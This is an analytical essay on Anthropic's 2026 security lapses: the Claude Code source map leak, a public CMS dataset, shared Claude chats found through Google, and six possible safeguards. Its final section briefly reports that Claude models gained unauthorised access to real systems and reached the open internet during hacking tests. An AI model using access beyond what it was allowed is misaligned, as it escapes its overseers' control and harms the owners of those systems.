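DPEX Network reported that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code had shipped with its *source map*. Programmers download Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies usually compress their code before publishing it there, which makes it hard for people to read. A source map is a file that links the compressed code back to the original so that engineers can trace faults.

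Accounts differ on where the original code was. Nolan wrote that Anthropic appeared to have uploaded all of it to npm along with the finished program. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the debugging file pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. If Axios is right, Anthropic made a second mistake by leaving that archive open to the public. The leak would then resemble the CMS exposure more than it first seems to, because in both cases an address in something Anthropic had published led outsiders to files they could open without logging in.

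DPEX Network blamed the stray file on a default setting. It wrote that Anthropic builds its software with Bun, a toolkit that includes source maps unless an engineer turns them off. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because if every version had carried a map, somebody would likely have noticed before 2.1.88. Something about that release must have been different.

Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who had examined the Mythos documents, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Fortune. The denial is only partly reassuring, because if nobody went around the safeguards, they were working as designed and still did not stop half a million lines from getting out.

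Paz also argued that large companies put code through several checks before release, "like a vault requiring several keys to open". He said one wrong setting or click seemed to have been enough at Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with his first criticism, since people can only bypass checks that exist, and Paz was judging the process from outside. But Anthropic's denial answers only the first criticism, because whatever checks the company had didn't stop the package.

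Anthropic promised "measures to prevent this from happening again" but did not tell Fortune what they were. According to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic had taken that code down.

Taking the code down the second time could not contain it, because developers had copied it within hours. Anthropic sent copyright complaints to GitHub, which hosted many of the copies. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* reported that the complaints reached more than 8,000 repositories instead of 96, an error that Anthropic later corrected. DPEX Network reported the larger figure as the size of Anthropic's response without mentioning that most of it was a mistake.

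Anthropic could at least shut off public access to the CMS data store, because it was in one place and had a setting for who could read it. People copy a software package onto their own computers once it is released, so a company has to catch the mistake before then.

The two leaks revealed some similar information. The code contained unreleased features and internal model performance figures, according to Axios, and DPEX Network named one of the features, a background agent called KAIROS. Paz was more worried about details of Anthropic's internal APIs and processes, which he thought could help skilled attackers get around the company's safeguards. Fortune described no such details in the data store.

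### Claude chats in Google's results

Cox (2026), in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data*, reported in July that strangers could find Claude users' chats and creations through Google. These included meeting notes, a therapy app apparently built with Claude, and a dashboard that seemed meant for medical billing data. Some chats reportedly contained home addresses or the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. This could be worse for the people affected than anything Fortune found in the data store, because anyone with a wallet's private key can take the money.

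This time the material belonged to Anthropic's users, whereas the company had said in March that no customer data was involved. It also took less skill to find, because a Google search was enough, while reading the Mythos post had required sending queries to an API.

Someone who shares a chat through a link may think of it as private because only the recipient has the link. An Anthropic employee could have thought the same about a document that had no web page. Google can normally read a page's contents only if the page opens without a login, so in both cases the material was private only until someone came across the address.

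Responsibility is harder to compare. In March, Anthropic's staff misjudged who could read the company's own files. The users in July may have chosen to share their chats, and whether they or Anthropic were more at fault depends on how clearly the sharing screen warned that strangers might find those chats.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, a different kind of incident because it involved a supplier's environment rather than a public default.

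### How far these cases form a pattern

In both March leaks, a single lapse in routine office work made confidential material public, and Anthropic seems to have learned of the problem from outsiders. If the accounts from iter.ca and DPEX Network are right, both leaks also began with a default that published material unless someone changed it, and nobody checked what outsiders could see.

The data store and source map exposures are fair evidence that Anthropic was weak at checking what it had made public, but poor evidence of a single underlying fault, because they involved different software and probably different teams. A rule requiring inspection of every software package would not have closed the data store, and making the data store private would not have kept the source map out of npm. The two Claude Code leaks, thirteen months apart, are much better evidence of a pattern, since the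 same product exposed its code in a similar way both times.

Some commentators overstated how similar the incidents were. DPEX Network called the March leaks "two separate packaging failures", but the CMS exposure involved no package. Built In counted three operational incidents in a single week by including the excessive copyright complaints. The complaints were embarrassing, but they removed material from public view rather than exposing it.

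Publicity also makes a cluster of incidents look tighter. After 26 March, a second lapse at Anthropic was certain to make news and be covered alongside the first, whereas a similar mistake at a less famous company might have gone unreported.

### Apple's two leaks

In her article on the data store, Nolan pointed out that Apple had made comparable mistakes on its own website. In 2018, the names of new iPhones appeared in its sitemap, a file that lists a website's pages for search engines, a few hours before the launch. The Mythos post was exposed in a similar way, in that staff had prepared a website for an announcement and a list meant for software included material that visitors couldn't yet see. Anthropic, however, didn't announce Mythos Preview until twelve days after Fortune's report.

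Apple's second mistake more closely resembled the Claude Code release. In late 2025, a developer discovered that Apple had published its redesigned App Store site with debugging files still active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code.

Nolan also mentioned leaks at Epic Games, Nintendo and Google, and exposed data about Tesla vehicles. Her examples show that large, experienced companies make these mistakes, but not how often, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and publicised.

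### Six safeguards, tested on the same files

The table shows how six safeguards would have worked if they had been in place before 13 March, when Anthropic last edited the Mythos post. It is based on the more likely case, that the sensitive files were stored in the Sanity dataset rather than the separate Media Library.

| Safeguard | The Mythos post | The retreat PDF and the parental-leave image | Main cost |
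|---|---|---|---|
| Private dataset | Protected | Hard to find, but open to anyone with the address | An access token for the web server |
| Keeping the post as a true draft | Protected | Not protected | Care from every editor and developer, every time |
| Separate store for unreleased material | Protected | Protected if the store checks logins for files too | Moving the material at launch |
| Private assets with signed addresses | Not protected | Protected | New code, and a move to the Media Library |
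| Regular scans from outside | Found after it was already readable | Found late, if someone recognised them | Staff time |
| Private default set by Sanity | Protected unless someone opened the dataset | The same as with a private dataset | Extra work for every new customer |

### A private dataset

Anthropic's second repair had much the same effect as this safeguard and stopped strangers from reading the Mythos post or its old versions. If Anthropic had closed the dataset this way from the start, Fortune and M1Astra would have needed a login or a token to retrieve the post.

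It would have given the files weaker protection. Strangers could no longer have listed the files, so they wouldn't have seen the title mentioning parental leave and would have found it practically impossible to discover the addresses. But anyone who already had a file's address could still have opened it. The retreat PDF was the most likely to leak this way, since a company presumably makes such a document to send to guests, who can forward the link.

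Of the measures here, this one would have protected the most for the effort involved. It requires only that the customer have a paid plan and that the web server hold a token, which brings a small risk of displaying drafts by accident. Anthropic made the change in one night, so it can't have been very difficult.

### A true draft

iter.ca ends with advice to other Sanity customers, who should either avoid publishing anything in the CMS that they want to keep private or turn off unauthenticated access. These are not equally good. Keeping the Mythos post as a draft would have hidden its text even in a public dataset, but uploaded files have no draft stage, so it would have done nothing for the retreat PDF or the image.

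It also has to work every time. It fails if even one editor publishes too early or one script creates a document without the draft prefix.

Sanity charges nothing extra for drafts, but they make building a page more awkward. A developer who wants to see the announcement in its finished design needs a preview version of the website with permission to read drafts. If the company hasn't set one up, the easy way to see the page is to publish the text in the CMS. The rule would therefore be realistic only if the company paid for a preview site.

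### A separate store for unreleased material

A company can keep embargoed texts and files out of its website's data store until launch day. DPEX Network recommended a less strict safeguard, which was to give storage for unpublished content the same security controls as "production systems", meaning the ones that serve the public. But unreleased material needs stricter controls than the live website. Taken literally, DPEX's recommendation would have changed nothing at Anthropic, because the Mythos post was already in the production system and had the same protection as the public pages beside it.

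A second Sanity dataset, set to private, would have protected the post but left the files open to anyone with their web addresses. An internal document system that requires a login to open any file would have protected the PDF and the image too, and it isn't obvious that either needed to be in a website's CMS. If the company had kept those two files in such a system and made the website's dataset private, strangers could not have opened any of the sensitive items that Fortune described.

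A separate store fails if people put things in the wrong place, which is roughly what happened in March. It also adds work on launch day, when somebody has to copy the text into the live dataset, upload the pictures again and repair the links between them while journalists and customers wait for the page. A team that has been through this once may start copying things into the live dataset a few days early.

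### Private assets with signed addresses

Marking a file as private protects it in a way that draft status does not. If Anthropic had kept the retreat PDF in Sanity's Media Library and marked it as private, a copied address would not have been enough to open it. Guests without a Sanity account could have used a signed address, which works until it expires. They could still have shared that address before then, so this safeguard limits a leak without ruling one out.

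The setting would not have protected the Mythos post, because it applies to files and the post was a document. A company that bought it to protect its announcements would have secured their images, but the text would still have been readable.

According to Sanity, developers have to create the signed addresses on a server, with a secret key that must never appear in the website's own code. Videos need a different method. Uploads to the Media Library are still public by default, so staff have to remember to make sensitive files private, although the upload window now shows the default.

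Anthropic had little time to adopt it, since Sanity had added the necessary features only that January. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic for not moving years of uploads by March.

### Scans from outside

In a scan, a person or program regularly tries to read the company's systems without logging in, then reports what was readable. This doesn't block access. If the post was readable from 13 March, a weekly scan would have found it by 20 March, six days before Fortune's report. A monthly scan would have had slightly less than an even chance of finding it before the report.

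A scan that follows links from page to page, as search engines do, would have found nothing, because no page linked to the post. To find the post, a scan would have had to query Sanity's API directly and compare the reply with the pages on the website. After Anthropic's first repair, even that would have missed the post, which was still in the revision history but no longer in ordinary replies.

Such a comparison would also have listed close to 3,000 unpublished assets, and a tired employee could easily have missed one PDF among them. A simpler test is to send the dataset a single request without logging in. If it returned data, that would have been enough to raise the alarm, but only if somebody at Anthropic thought a public dataset was a problem. An engineer who had left it public on purpose would have dismissed the warning.

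The same idea would have worked better for Claude Code. DPEX Network recommended having a second person check the package's contents before a release. Such a check takes little effort and prevents the leak, whereas a scan of a website usually finds material that is already exposed.

### A private default set by the supplier

If Sanity made new datasets private by default, strangers could not read documents or look up file addresses merely because an administrator overlooked the setting.

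It is less certain that a private default would have protected Anthropic. With that default, a developer whose new website gets no content back from the CMS has to choose between creating a token and storing it safely on the server, or making the dataset public, which is quicker. The dataset might hold only ordinary blog posts at that stage, so making it public would look harmless. If the developer did that, the Mythos post would still have gone into a public dataset years later.

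If Sanity made new datasets private by default, every beginner would have to set up access before seeing a first page, and Sanity would have to offer private datasets on its free plan, which now has only public ones. Sanity also couldn't switch existing datasets to private without breaking websites that rely on open access, so the change wouldn't protect older customers unless they acted themselves.

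A warning might work nearly as well. If the publish button in a public dataset showed a warning that anyone on the internet could read the document as soon as it was published, an editor working on a secret announcement would probably stop. The warning would not help when a script creates the document.

### Anthropic's later statements on its security

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a long account of its security work published on 31 August 2026, mentions neither the CMS exposure nor the Claude Code release. It responds instead to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In three cases, this happened because an outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet.

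According to the account, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in early April, soon after the two leaks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work.

The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic gives other reasons. It says Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, the company's use of AI agents had outgrown the usual controls, and it was adding new systems quickly. Two embarrassing leaks in the last week of March may have made it easier to persuade people to stop work on new features, but that is a guess, and an effort of this size probably took more than a few days to plan.

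Little of the security work Anthropic lists would have protected a website's CMS. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to customer data, but it says the March exposure involved neither its AI systems nor customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify one another's identity. These are sensible priorities, since stolen weights would do far more damage than a blog post leaked early. The list doesn't show whether anyone now checks what the company's outside suppliers make public.

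After the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and it now wants that configuration verified before every test. The secrecy of the Mythos post in March also depended on a single setting, and checking that setting before the text went into the CMS would have prevented the leak.

Anthropic's next report was also about tests. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) described how the company searched its records in September and found four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. The same partner had built all four evaluations.

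In October, Anthropic also had to describe its risks to investors when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), which begins with the dangers of the models themselves. Anthropic told investors that Claude was writing a large and growing share of its code, and that misaligned behaviour by its models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". In March, the company had stressed that no AI tool played any part in the mistake.
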